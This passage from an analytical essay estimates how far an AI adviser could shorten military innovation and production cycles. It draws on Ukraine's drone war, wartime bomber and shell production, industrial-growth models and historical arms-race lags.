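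New battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months before something replaced it in 2022, three or four months in 2024, and barely four to six weeks by early 2025, according to The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. If a drone takes two months to reach mass production and then stays useful for six weeks, its makers have to start on the next version before the enemy has countered the current one.

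None of these sources times every step. The following breakdown is invented, but it adds up to the two months that RUSI recorded.

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Soldiers report a problem and engineers find the cause | 1 |
| Engineers change the design | 1 |
| A workshop builds samples and soldiers try them in combat | 2 |
| The company obtains parts and starts production | 3 |
| The drones reach units and pilots learn to fly them | 1 |

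An oracle that diagnosed faults and redesigned drones instantly would cut at most two weeks from the eight-week cycle. If soldiers also trusted it enough to halve the combat trial, the cycle would take five weeks, making it 1.6 times as fast.

Official approval can take longer than all these steps combined. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army with technology, told The Strategist that her organisation invented a mobile drone repair workshop in early 2023 and needed nine months to get it certified.

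### Radio jamming and fibre-optic control

Ukrainian troops began using Mavic drones to find Russian columns in spring 2022. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a field study for the French think tank Ifri, traces what followed. Russia answered with truck-mounted jammers that drowned out the drones' radio signals, and by autumn 2022 the Ukrainians had added amplifiers and remote antennas. First-person-view (FPV) attack drones appeared in early 2023. Over that year, jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that soldiers could take almost anywhere.

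A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming because it unreels a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, but the cable cost $1,000 for 500 metres. At that price, 10 kilometres would have cost $20,000, 40 times the price of a $500 drone.

On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented a Russian fibre-optic drone, and Molloy reports that Ukrainians reproduced it a week later. But CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields* says Kyiv did not at first think such drones necessary. Russia increased production from November 2024, and by January 2025 a Ukrainian brigade spokesperson was reporting Russian fibre-optic drones along the entire front (Diakonov 2025, *Russian forces increasingly using drones controlled via fibre optic cable*). Ukrainian brigades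 were flying their own by August 2025, but DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) described Ukraine as still racing to catch up.

Ukraine therefore took a week to copy the drone but more than 17 months to match Russia's use of it. Better drawings would not have provided the cable that the drone needed. The manufacturer Molloy interviewed said his industry had bought its spools from China, as Russia did, and that cable production grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025.

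Neither side has found a reliable defence against fibre-optic drones. The cable makes a drone heavier and slower and can catch on trees, so soldiers shoot at the drones with shotguns or hang nets in their way. Sometimes the drones tangle in one another's cables. In May 2025, The National's *Russia to unleash fibre optic drone weapon to penetrate Ukraine lines* suggested that Ukraine could develop a system to defeat these slower drones. In early 2026, Ukraine's Arms Monitor still knew of no effective countermeasure, according to its *Unmanned Tech Brief inaugural edition*. Molloy reports that the typical range has reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and some drones reportedly fly much farther.

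### Long-range attack drones and interceptors

In autumn 2022 Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones, an Iranian design that flies hundreds of kilometres to its target. Russia now makes its own version. Each costs roughly $35,000 to $45,000, while a missile that can shoot one down may cost millions. Ukraine needed a cheaper defence. An interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $5,000, according to Molloy.

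When a Ukrainian instructor proposed flying drones into other drones around 2023, soldiers thought it impossible. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone for the first time. Interceptor drones became a priority in late 2024 as Russia sent more Shahed drones, according to C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian interceptor drones now down 30% of Russian air targets*. By December 2025 the military was receiving nearly 950 interceptors a day, according to the official figure in ArmyInform's *Almost 950 per day* (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops now receive over 1,500 interceptor drones per day* (2026) reports that deliveries had passed 1,500 a day by January 2026.

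Interceptors now account for about a third of the air targets that Ukraine destroys. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that the number of places hit by long-range drones fell from 979 in October to 515 in March. Other defences bring down the rest of the targets, so interceptors probably explain only part of this decline.

Russia was changing its drones at the same time, fitting antennas that better resisted satellite-navigation jamming and introducing a faster, jet-powered version. Ukraine's defence ministry showed an interceptor bringing one of these down on 2 December 2025, in a video that UNITED24 Media reproduced. By April 2026 Russia was sending more Shaheds at higher altitudes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026).

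An attacker can offset a better defence by launching more drones of the same design. If Russia launches 500 drones and Ukraine stops 90% of them, 50 get through. If Russia launches 1,000, Ukraine has to stop 95% to keep the number at 50. Molloy reports a record attack of 999 drones on 24 March 2026 and an interception rate of 92% in May.

| | Fibre-optic control | Interceptor drones |
|---|---|---|
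| Problem | Jamming of FPV drones, from 2023 | Shahed attacks, from autumn 2022 |
| First documented use | March 2024 | February 2024 |
| Wide use | January 2025, by Russia | December 2025, by Ukraine |
| Time from first to wide use | 10 months | 22 months |
| Enemy's answer | Guns and nets, but nothing reliable after two years | Faster, higher and more numerous drones, within two years or so |

Fibre-optic control took about two years to go from problem to wide use, and interceptors took a little over three. The change in the war as a whole took longer than any single redesign. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025.

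### Output, parts and pilots

Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. Ukraine made more than 2 million FPV drones in 2024 and, by Molloy's count, 4.5 million in 2025. Its armed forces received about 3 million in 2025 (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). The government aims to produce more than 7 million drones of all kinds in 2026. On 11 October 2026, the defence ministry said that deliveries so far that year were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

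Estimates of Russian output vary widely. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, but Molloy writes that Russia made millions of FPV drones in 2025. Kostiuk and colleagues think Russia can expand production faster than Ukraine. The figures for long-range attacks are firmer. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, about two-fifths of them decoys.

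Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine's government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could produce. Ukraine and Russia also both depend on Chinese parts. Molloy found that Ukraine depended almost entirely on China for some components, such as magnets, motors and processors, though some manufacturers had reduced their dependence.

Trained people are harder to replace than drones, and each army tries to kill the other's pilots. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that Ukraine cannot shorten its training cycles. Interceptor crews also need radar and people who can read it. The Ukrainian defence minister said in April 2026 that the country could produce two to three times as many interceptors as its forces needed, so factories were no longer the main limit on their use. Remote control may help by letting a pilot in Kyiv fly an interceptor hundreds of kilometres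 away.

### A model of alternating advantage

Suppose side A fields a new drone and has the advantage for the *b* weeks side B needs to counter it. B then has the advantage for the *a* weeks A needs to respond. Over a full round of *a* + *b* weeks, A has the advantage for *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time.

| A's response time | B's response time | A's share of the time | Length of each A lead |
|---|---|---|---|
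| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 50% | 6 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 67% | 6 weeks |
| 1 week | 6 weeks | 86% | 6 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 50% | 3 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 24 weeks | 80% | 24 weeks |

If advice halves A's response time from six weeks to three, A has the advantage for two-thirds of the time instead of half. But each of A's leads still lasts six weeks, because it ends only when B responds. Faster redesign shortens the periods when A is behind, and if B gets an equally good adviser, A's share of the time returns to half. A gets longer leads only from weapons that B finds hard to answer, as in the last row. Fibre-optic drones were such a weapon, although Ukraine could copy them even when it could not stop them.

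The formula has no term for the number of drones each side produces. If each side needs another ten weeks to equip enough units for a new drone to matter, each takes 16 weeks to respond. Halving A's six-week redesign then cuts its response time to 13 weeks and raises its share from 50% to 55%, compared with 67% without the extra ten weeks.

Numbers can also outweigh quality. If one side sends 1,000 old drones and jamming stops 80% of them, 200 get through. That is more than if the other side sends 150 new drones that nobody can stop. In practice, old types fly alongside new ones, and Molloy's interviewees still found radio-controlled drones useful after fibre-optic ones had spread.

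In the model, every advantage is also equally valuable and the two sides take turns, while Russia and Ukraine change many things at once. Temporary leads can still affect a war. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that continuing drone innovation has reversed recent Russian gains.

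### Whether an oracle could anticipate the next countermeasure

In the eight-week cycle above, an oracle that saved two weeks would raise its owner's share from 50% to 57% if the rival still needed eight weeks. The oracle could raise that share much more by preparing an answer before the enemy acted. The owner would then need only the time to produce and deliver the answer, and could do some of that in advance too.

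Fibre-optic drones show how foresight might have helped. A Ukrainian company had a working one in 2022, and the advantage of a cable over a radio link was already known. An oracle could have predicted that small jammers would spread and that cable would become the scarce part. If Ukraine had believed it and started making cable that year, it might have used these drones widely before Russia did. The advice would have been about what to manufacture, since the company already had a design.

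Predicting an enemy's decisions is harder than predicting how a drone will fly, because the enemy can change its plans when it sees what the other side is preparing. If Ukraine had stocked up on defences against one kind of drone, Russia could have put its money into another. An oracle could still design countermeasures to the five or six most likely moves and update them every week, but its owner would have to pay for parts and trials for several countermeasures, most of which it would never use.

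Kostiuk and colleagues point out that lessons about drones, AI and jamming can go out of date within weeks, so Lavelle's warning about an AI cut off from combat reports applies strongly here. An article from the Modern War Institute argues that systems stay useful through continuous testing at the front, and that ordinary test ranges probably don't reproduce the jamming there. An adviser that kept working from daily reports and captured drones would therefore be much more useful than one that delivered a perfect design and stopped.

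The oracle may help most with software. A drone that can recognise its target and finish its attack alone does not need a radio link for the last part of its flight, so jamming would not stop it then. Both armies have such drones, but Molloy describes the guidance as immature and unreliable at scale, and suggests that it may take one to five years to mature. An oracle could write reliable software immediately, and its owner could copy it in days to every drone that had a suitable camera and processor. Drones without them would need new parts, but Ukraine, which was making more than 300,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, could fit those parts to new ones. This would be a far larger gain than saving two weeks on each redesign.

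### Missiles, aircraft and ships

The drone industry's methods have already spread to some larger weapons. Molloy calls long-range attack drones effectively low-cost cruise missiles. Ukraine launched 110 long-range drones in January 2024 and was launching about 7,000 a month by March 2026. Kostiuk and colleagues credit uncrewed boats with helping Ukraine push back a much stronger Russian fleet and secure its sea export routes. These weapons carry no crew, so their makers can accept failures that would be intolerable in a fighter or a frigate.

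Ukraine did not get its tanks, high-end missiles or crewed aircraft this way. CSIS reports that its leaders kept a separate purchasing system for traditional weapons because commercial companies could not replace the established manufacturers in time. Such weapons need long-term investment, certified factories and specialised engineers. Kostiuk and colleagues add that Ukraine's most capable missiles have decisive effects, but Ukraine cannot scale them up. Ground robots are also cheap and uncrewed, but they have developed more slowly than flying drones, partly because of rough terrain and poor communications.

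Mistakes also become much more serious as weapons get larger. A drone maker can send 20 imperfect samples to the front and learn from the ones that crash. A shipyard that finds a fault in a half-built frigate may have to cut out finished work, and a fault in a fighter can kill its pilot. Flawless design would help more with frigates and fighters than with drones, because each avoided mistake would save months instead of days, but the remaining steps would also take months or years.

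An oracle's owner might avoid some of this delay by asking for many small weapons instead of one large one. Ukraine's drone boats and long-range drones show that this can work against ships and refineries. Small drones cannot yet carry troops across an ocean or hide underwater for months, so the owner would still need ships and submarines. The owner could change the software and drones on these vessels within weeks, but a new hull would take years.

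## From a prototype to useful quantities

Ukraine was able to increase drone production from thousands a year to millions because workshops assembled the drones from commercial parts. Most weapons need parts that aren't sold commercially and production machines that have to be built first. The case for a large lead therefore also depends on whether advice can shorten production. In the earlier formula, time saved in production is part of *s*, the share of the remaining time that advice can save once the time spent on design and design errors has been eliminated.

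### What a factory needs before it can start

To make 500 combat helmets a day, a manufacturer needs presses and moulds, and machine tools to cut and repair the moulds. A factory that shapes metal needs dies, the hard steel forms that press or forge each part. The manufacturer needs suppliers who can deliver the same fibre and resin every week. The army has to qualify each supplier, which means testing samples of its material, and usually tests again if the supplier changes. The manufacturer also needs enough electricity, trained workers, and inspectors with accurate gauges.

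Specialised machines and new buildings usually take longest to obtain. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the wait for standard machinery at weeks and for specialised machinery at up to a year or more. Most factories take one to two years to build. The fastest large projects take about six months, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. New sources of material can take longer still if they require a new mine or chemical plant.

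The owner can arrange all of these at once, so whichever arrives last determines how long the owner waits. If the presses arrive last, an oracle could shorten the wait by telling the owner on the first day exactly which ones to order.

### How practice reduces labour

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time total output doubled. The usual formula is:

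*y* = *a* · *x*^(−*b*)

Here *y* is the labour that unit number *x* takes, *a* is the labour for the first unit, and *b* sets how quickly labour falls. (Wright instead tracked the average labour for all units built so far.) If each doubling reduces labour to 80% of its previous level, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. The second aircraft takes 80% as much labour as the first, the fourth takes 64%, and the hundredth takes about 23%.

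If a factory's whole workforce needs a month to build the first aircraft, on this curve it needs about 33 months to build 100. If advice gave the workers some of the benefit of experience before they started, they would begin further along the curve.

| Experience that advice replaces | Labour for the first aircraft | Time to build 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33 months |
| 9 aircraft | 48% | 29 months |
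| 99 aircraft | 23% | 20 months |
| 999 aircraft | 11% | 11 months |

Advice that replaces the experience of building nine aircraft more than halves the labour for the first one, but shortens the batch by only four months because the workers would have learned those lessons early anyway. Advice has to replace the experience of building about a thousand aircraft to triple the speed.

How much of that experience an oracle could supply depends on what causes the curve. Some of the improvement comes from better decisions, such as a different order of assembly or a fixture that holds a part at the right angle, which an oracle could specify before work began. Some comes from workers becoming quicker with their hands and from technicians adjusting particular machines, as Chinese foundries had to do with turbine blades. Factories also buy better equipment as orders grow, and an owner who knew from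 the start what to buy would still have to pay for it and wait for delivery. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes well enough to say which row of the table would apply to a factory with an oracle.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) collects estimates of how many times output must double before costs halve. Hardware industries need about 1 to 2.5 doublings, and the whole economy needs 3, which is close to an 80% curve. Computer chips improved far faster, needing only 0.2. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy suggested that these rates reflect human intelligence, and that a superintelligence would learn more from each unit. That is plausible, and solar panels show how much there was to learn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than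 100,000-fold. That is a fall of about 27% per doubling. Some of the savings came from better cells and processes that an oracle might have described in 1976, and some from building much larger factories.

### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

When Ford agreed to mass-produce the B-24 Liberator bomber in 1941, it received a design that already worked. Consolidated Aircraft had flown the first B-24 in December 1939 and was building more in California. Ford began constructing a plant at Willow Run, Michigan, that spring and aimed to finish a bomber every hour. The monthly figures below are approximate because published counts differ.

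| Date | Progress at Willow Run |
|---|---|
| April 1941 | Construction begins |
| September 1942 | First complete bomber |
| January 1943 | About 30 bombers a month |
| June 1943 | About 190 a month |
| December 1943 | About 365 a month |
| 1944 | More than 400 a month at the peak |

Ford took about 17 months to produce its first bomber and another 15 months to reach 365 a month. The early output was so disappointing that people mocked the plant.

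Better advice would have helped with several of Ford's difficulties. Consolidated's workers fitted many parts by hand, so its drawings were not precise enough for mass production and Ford had to redraw them. Ford then made hard steel dies like those it used for cars, which were fast and accurate but slow to alter, and the Army kept changing the bomber in response to combat reports. Eventually the Army let Ford build large batches to a fixed design and had other workshops make the latest changes afterwards. An oracle could have supplied production drawings immediately and recommended that arrangement from the beginning, though it could not have known what crews would learn in combat.

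Ford also struggled to find and keep workers. The plant stood in farmland with too little housing nearby, and many new employees soon left for the armed forces or for jobs closer to home. Moving some of the work to other factories eased the shortage. An adviser might have recommended that too, but Ford would still have had to build and equip the plant and train tens of thousands of people. Advice would probably have saved the most time during the 15 months between the first bomber and a rate of 365 a month. If it had halved that period, Ford would have reached that rate in about 25 months instead of 32.

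### American artillery shells since 2022

An artillery shell is far simpler than a bomber, and the United States already had a working design, the M795, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The US Army aimed to raise production of 155-millimetre shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army spent $4.5 billion on production between February 2022 and September 2025.

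| Date | Shells a month |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 14,000 |
| 2023 | More than 28,000 |
| Late summer 2024 to July 2025 | 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 |

The 2023 figure comes from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, which also reported that the Army expected to make 70,000 to 80,000 a month by the end of the following year. Instead, output stopped growing. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that in June 2025 an official still thought the Army would reach 100,000 a month only a few months late. A month later, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the rate had not changed for nearly a year. In Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*, an Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials, among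 other things.

The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) found that the supply of hollow steel shell bodies limited production, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). One set of factories forges the bodies and another fills them with explosive. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the planned and actual output of each plant that makes the bodies.

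| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

Task & Purpose also gives a total of 46,000 bodies, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. The published accounts do not explain the difference.

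The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made an acceptable shell body. The contractor, General Dynamics, had bought equipment for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the slightly longer and heavier M795. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the inspector general as saying that officials accepted this plan because the equipment was already available. They expected adapting it to be faster than obtaining new M795 equipment.

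An oracle could have prevented that mistake, or perhaps explained how to adapt the machines. It might also have suggested using them to make the M107, accepting a shorter range to get more shells. That would have worked only if the machines could make M107 bodies to American specifications, which nobody had shown. If the machines were unsuitable for either shell, the best advice in 2022 would have been to order new ones. That would have spared the Army more than three years of failure, but not the wait for delivery that it had been trying to avoid.

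Mesquite accounts for 30,000 of the 55,000 missing shell bodies, and problems with upgrading equipment at Scranton account for another 20,000. Even with Mesquite working as planned, the Army would have had only about 76,000 bodies a month. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027, but more filling capacity will not help until there are more bodies to fill. Explosives and propellants may be the next limit. Roaten reported in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* that an Army official still found production of both slow to start.

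The Army now plans for Mesquite to produce 20,000 bodies a month, with another 9,000 coming from new suppliers by December 2028. General Dynamics will reportedly spend $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment. The full increase may therefore take more than six years from the start of the war, whereas Ford built Willow Run and reached 365 bombers a month in less than three. Part of the difference is urgency, since Ford was working in an economy mobilised for war. A government that felt equally threatened today would presumably have paid for several new plants at once in case one failed.

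### Designs for factories that already exist

An oracle's owner could avoid much of this waiting by asking for a weapon that existing factories can make. A firm that makes motorcycle helmets already has presses and trained workers. If the oracle designed the combat helmet for that firm's machines, the army might wait only for new moulds. The oracle could also replace a scarce resin with a common one, or a special fastener with one that hardware suppliers stock in large numbers.

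Suppose an army wants 10,000 missiles. An ordinary programme spends 18 months equipping a factory. Output then rises steadily from zero to 400 missiles a month over 16 months, and stays there.

| Production plan | Equipping | Rise to full rate | Full monthly rate | Time to 10,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 months | 16 months | 400 | 51 months |
| Advice halves the rise | 18 months | 8 months | 400 | 47 months |
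| Design also suits an existing factory | 4 months | 8 months | 400 | 33 months |
| Design suits two such factories | 4 months | 8 months | 800 in total | 21 months |

Teaching the workforce faster saves four months. Fitting the design to existing factories saves a further 14 months with one factory or 26 with two. With two factories, advice removes about 60% of the production time, so *s* can be large for the right product.

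The numbers are invented, and the last two rows assume that suitable factories exist and can stop their current production, and that a missile simple enough for them to make would still be good enough. Car factories can make brackets, motors and wiring, but not single-crystal turbine blades. Replacing a scarce part also takes time if the army must qualify the new one. For shells, Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, told reporters in 2023 that building factories and filling them with advanced machine tools was "really the only way to do it", according to Defense Daily.

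Better machine tools could also speed up production. *Toward deep automation* argues that fast production often requires many specialised machines, and that designing them is a costly bottleneck which AI could remove. Computer-controlled cutting machines and 3D printers could then make the parts, if the AI designed each part to suit the available tools. Because this argument concerns design, it would also apply to an oracle. The oracle's owner would still need existing tools to build the first new machines, and those tools may already be in use.

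Governments can also prepare before any oracle exists. Lavelle proposes in his Modern War Institute article that the United States buy steady quantities of cheap, short-lived weapons, using money it now spends maintaining old ones. Factory workers would stay in practice, and the armed forces would regularly get newer designs. An oracle's owner who had done this would benefit from advice sooner than one who had let its factories close.

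### Better-directed workers

Forethought expects AI to raise physical output considerably before robots replace workers. An AI would direct people through cameras and microphones, much as Cotra imagined, and would also reorganise whole factories. Forethought multiplies three rough gains: workers become twice as productive, better management triples firms' output, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs. Together these would raise output 12-fold, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

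This estimate of industrial growth is the closest to what an oracle could do, because people still do the work, but it is very uncertain. The threefold gain for firms comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and top firms often have better machines as well as better managers. A better schedule cannot triple the number of shell bodies made by forging presses that already run day and night. But many factories have spare hours. A plant that runs one eight-hour shift on weekdays uses its machines for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so extra shifts could roughly quadruple its output if it could find the people, materials and time for repairs.

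### Industry that doubles every year

An industry could grow much faster if its machines could make more machines without human workers. Forethought and Binder both estimate how quickly such an industry could double in size.

Forethought starts with American manufacturing, which each year produces output worth about half its physical capital. If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Forethought then assumes that superhuman AI would run everything two to four times better, which shortens the doubling time to a year or less. A separate calculation, based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself, also gives about a year. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Forethought calls this a rough research note and is not very confident in the method.

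Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed calculation using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steelmaking needs ore, electricity and machinery, for example, and making machinery needs steel. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace human labour, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. The calculation uses the production methods of 2017, so it requires no new science.

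Electricity is the slowest part. In an economy that relied on today's solar panels, the power sector would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, while the machine-tool industry would need about a month. A LessWrong reader had objected to Forethought that a factory running on solar power must first recover the energy that went into its panels.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* examines how far better design could reduce this delay. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it repays its energy in ten days, and an economy powered by such panels cannot double much faster than that. Binder designs a minimal solar power system with very thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, it repays its energy in about ten days. When he adds the energy needed to build factories and the time materials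 spend in processing, the system could double in about 16 days. Even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain, each version he considers could double within about a month.

This estimate is a good example of what design alone might contribute, since most of the gain comes from using less material and accepting a short life. But it covers only the power supply, not a whole army. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could grow more slowly, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. Readers of his first article disputed whether chips would limit the growth of everything else. He replied that chips make up a small part of the capital required, so a growing economy could build extra chip factories early, though he had not studied the question in detail.

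Binder's case that raw materials would not stop this growth is fairly strong at the scale of the world economy. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive copper and nickel would slow growth little. Cheap oil would still run out after the economy had grown severalfold. The minimal solar system would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's present power use, unless engineers changed the design or found new sources. A single country is in a weaker position because it may have to import ore that rivals control, as the Soviet Union found with uranium.

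### Building the first robots

These models all assume abundant robot labour. An owner that has only advice must first build the robots, using human workers and existing factories. The doubling times therefore describe what could happen after the owner has finished a large part of the work.

Binder says the necessary factories and machines do not yet exist. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, he models the transition from today's economy, which makes many consumer goods and comparatively little machinery. With factories running around the clock and realistic construction delays, electricity output takes about four years to double the first time. Those four years start only once AI and robots can do every job. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for their components would save a few months at most. Later doublings are faster because by then the economy makes mostly machinery, metals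 and power.

The owner might build the first robots quickly. Humanoid robots need motors, batteries, metal and electronics much like those in cars, so car factories could convert to making robots. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world could plausibly make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand rose sharply. People have so far made fewer than 100,000, according to Forethought. If that stock doubled every year, it would take more than six years to reach 10 million. Converted car factories could reach that number much sooner, because they would not have to wait for robots to build more robots.

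An oracle could design these robots and write their control software. But the robots would need AI to run them from minute to minute, so an owner who switched them on would have AI systems acting in the world as well as an adviser. Until enough of the robots were working, the owner would depend on the same human welders, toolmakers and lorry drivers as everyone else.

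## How quickly rivals follow a first demonstration

While an oracle's owner equips its factories, rivals can start work on an equivalent. The case for a large lead depends on rivals not finishing before the owner has the weapon in useful quantity. Past arms races give some idea of how long rivals take to copy a weapon they badly want.

### Three ways to measure the delay

Follower lag is the time between the first demonstration of a technology and a rival's equivalent. Its length depends on whether the rival is counted as having an equivalent when it first demonstrates the technology, when it equips its first unit with it, or when it has built as many as the leader has.

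In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed several races between states for strategically important technologies. Grace summarises the leads in these races as a few months to a few years. The table below takes six technologies from Bostrom's list and adds HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting. The dates are for first demonstrations, except for battleships, where they are for entry into service.

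| Technology | First | Rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2.8 years |
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4.1 years |
| Two-stage fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3.1 years |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1.3 years |
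| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, August 1968 | Soviet Union, 1973 | About 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, December 1977 | Russia, January 2010 | 32 years |

In half of these races the rival followed within three years. Some of the lags would be shorter if lesser achievements counted. In August 1953, nine months after the first American fusion test, the Soviet Union tested a less powerful bomb that relied partly on fusion. The first American in space flew about three weeks after Yuri Gagarin but did not reach orbit.

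A first demonstration can also come long before anything useful. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, first flew two months before the Anglo-French Concorde, but it later carried passengers for only about seven months. In The Washington Post, Andrea and Mauro Gilli cite it as a failed attempt at copying because Soviet spies had obtained Concorde's designs but Soviet metallurgy was not good enough to reproduce them. The Soviet space shuttle flew once, seven and a half years after the American shuttle first flew, and never entered service.

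Four of the technologies have records good enough to compare all three measures. The years in the next table run from the leader's first demonstration. For the F-22, an American stealth fighter, this was the prototype's first flight in 1990.

| Technology | Rival's first demonstration | Rival's first service unit | Rival's matching quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| British all-big-gun battleship | 2.8 years | 2.8 years | Never |
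| American fission bomb | 4 years | 6 years or more | About 33 years, counting all nuclear warheads |
| Soviet intercontinental missile | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | Within 4 years |
| American F-22 fighter | 20 years | 26 years | Within 36 years |

Germany quickly followed Britain in building an all-big-gun battleship but never came close to the British total. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, it had 16 such battleships against Britain's 28. With intercontinental missiles, the follower overtook the leader. The Soviet Union flew one first, but the United States put its own on alert in October 1959, at about the same time as the Soviet Union, and soon had many more. A country with stronger industry can therefore be second to demonstrate a weapon and still be first to field it in useful numbers.

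The table includes only races that a rival chose to enter, mostly between two superpowers willing to spend enormous sums. China first put a person into orbit in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union, largely because it had other priorities for decades. No country except the United States has landed people on the Moon. Including such cases would lengthen the average lag, while including cheap weapons would shorten it. Ukrainians, for example, reproduced a Russian fibre-optic drone within a week. The table is a reasonable guide only to how quickly a rival would follow if it were rich, alarmed and already had most of the necessary industry.

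### What makes the lag short or long

The shortest lags occur when the rival has nearly finished its own version. After Sputnik, the US Army launched America's first satellite within 84 days of getting permission, because it already had a suitable rocket. The four-month lag between the two launches measures how long the government took to choose and prepare that rocket, and is almost useless for estimating how long a satellite launcher takes to develop.

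Japan and the United States thought of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain did but built theirs more slowly, according to the political scientist Robert Farley in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). Britain began *Dreadnought* in 1905 and, according to *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006), built it in secrecy and at unprecedented speed.

A first demonstration proves to rivals that a technology is possible, so they can commit money with less fear of a dead end, as Stalin's government did after Hiroshima. Espionage helps too. Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said cyber theft made foreign weapons cheaper and quicker to develop, according to Warrior Maven.

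Rivals can also buy from the same suppliers. Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from a Japanese company that broke export controls to sell them.

Lags get longer when the rival lacks materials or industry, as the Soviet bomb programme did, or does not know that it has fallen behind. The United States flew its first stealth aircraft in secret and did not admit having any until 1988, so the 32-year lag in the table includes 11 years with no public demonstration for rivals to react to. A rival may also hear about a weapon and decide against it. Germany's naval leaders knew of the all-big-gun idea from 1903 but kept designing older types until late 1905, partly because the political coalition that funded the navy might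 not have accepted costlier ships. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal before its new battleships could use it, and did not finish until 1914.

### The argument that copying has become harder

The longest lag in the table is also the most recent. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this is to be expected, because weapons have become so complex that latecomers have lost most of the advantage of copying the leader. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that copying saves latecomers time and money.

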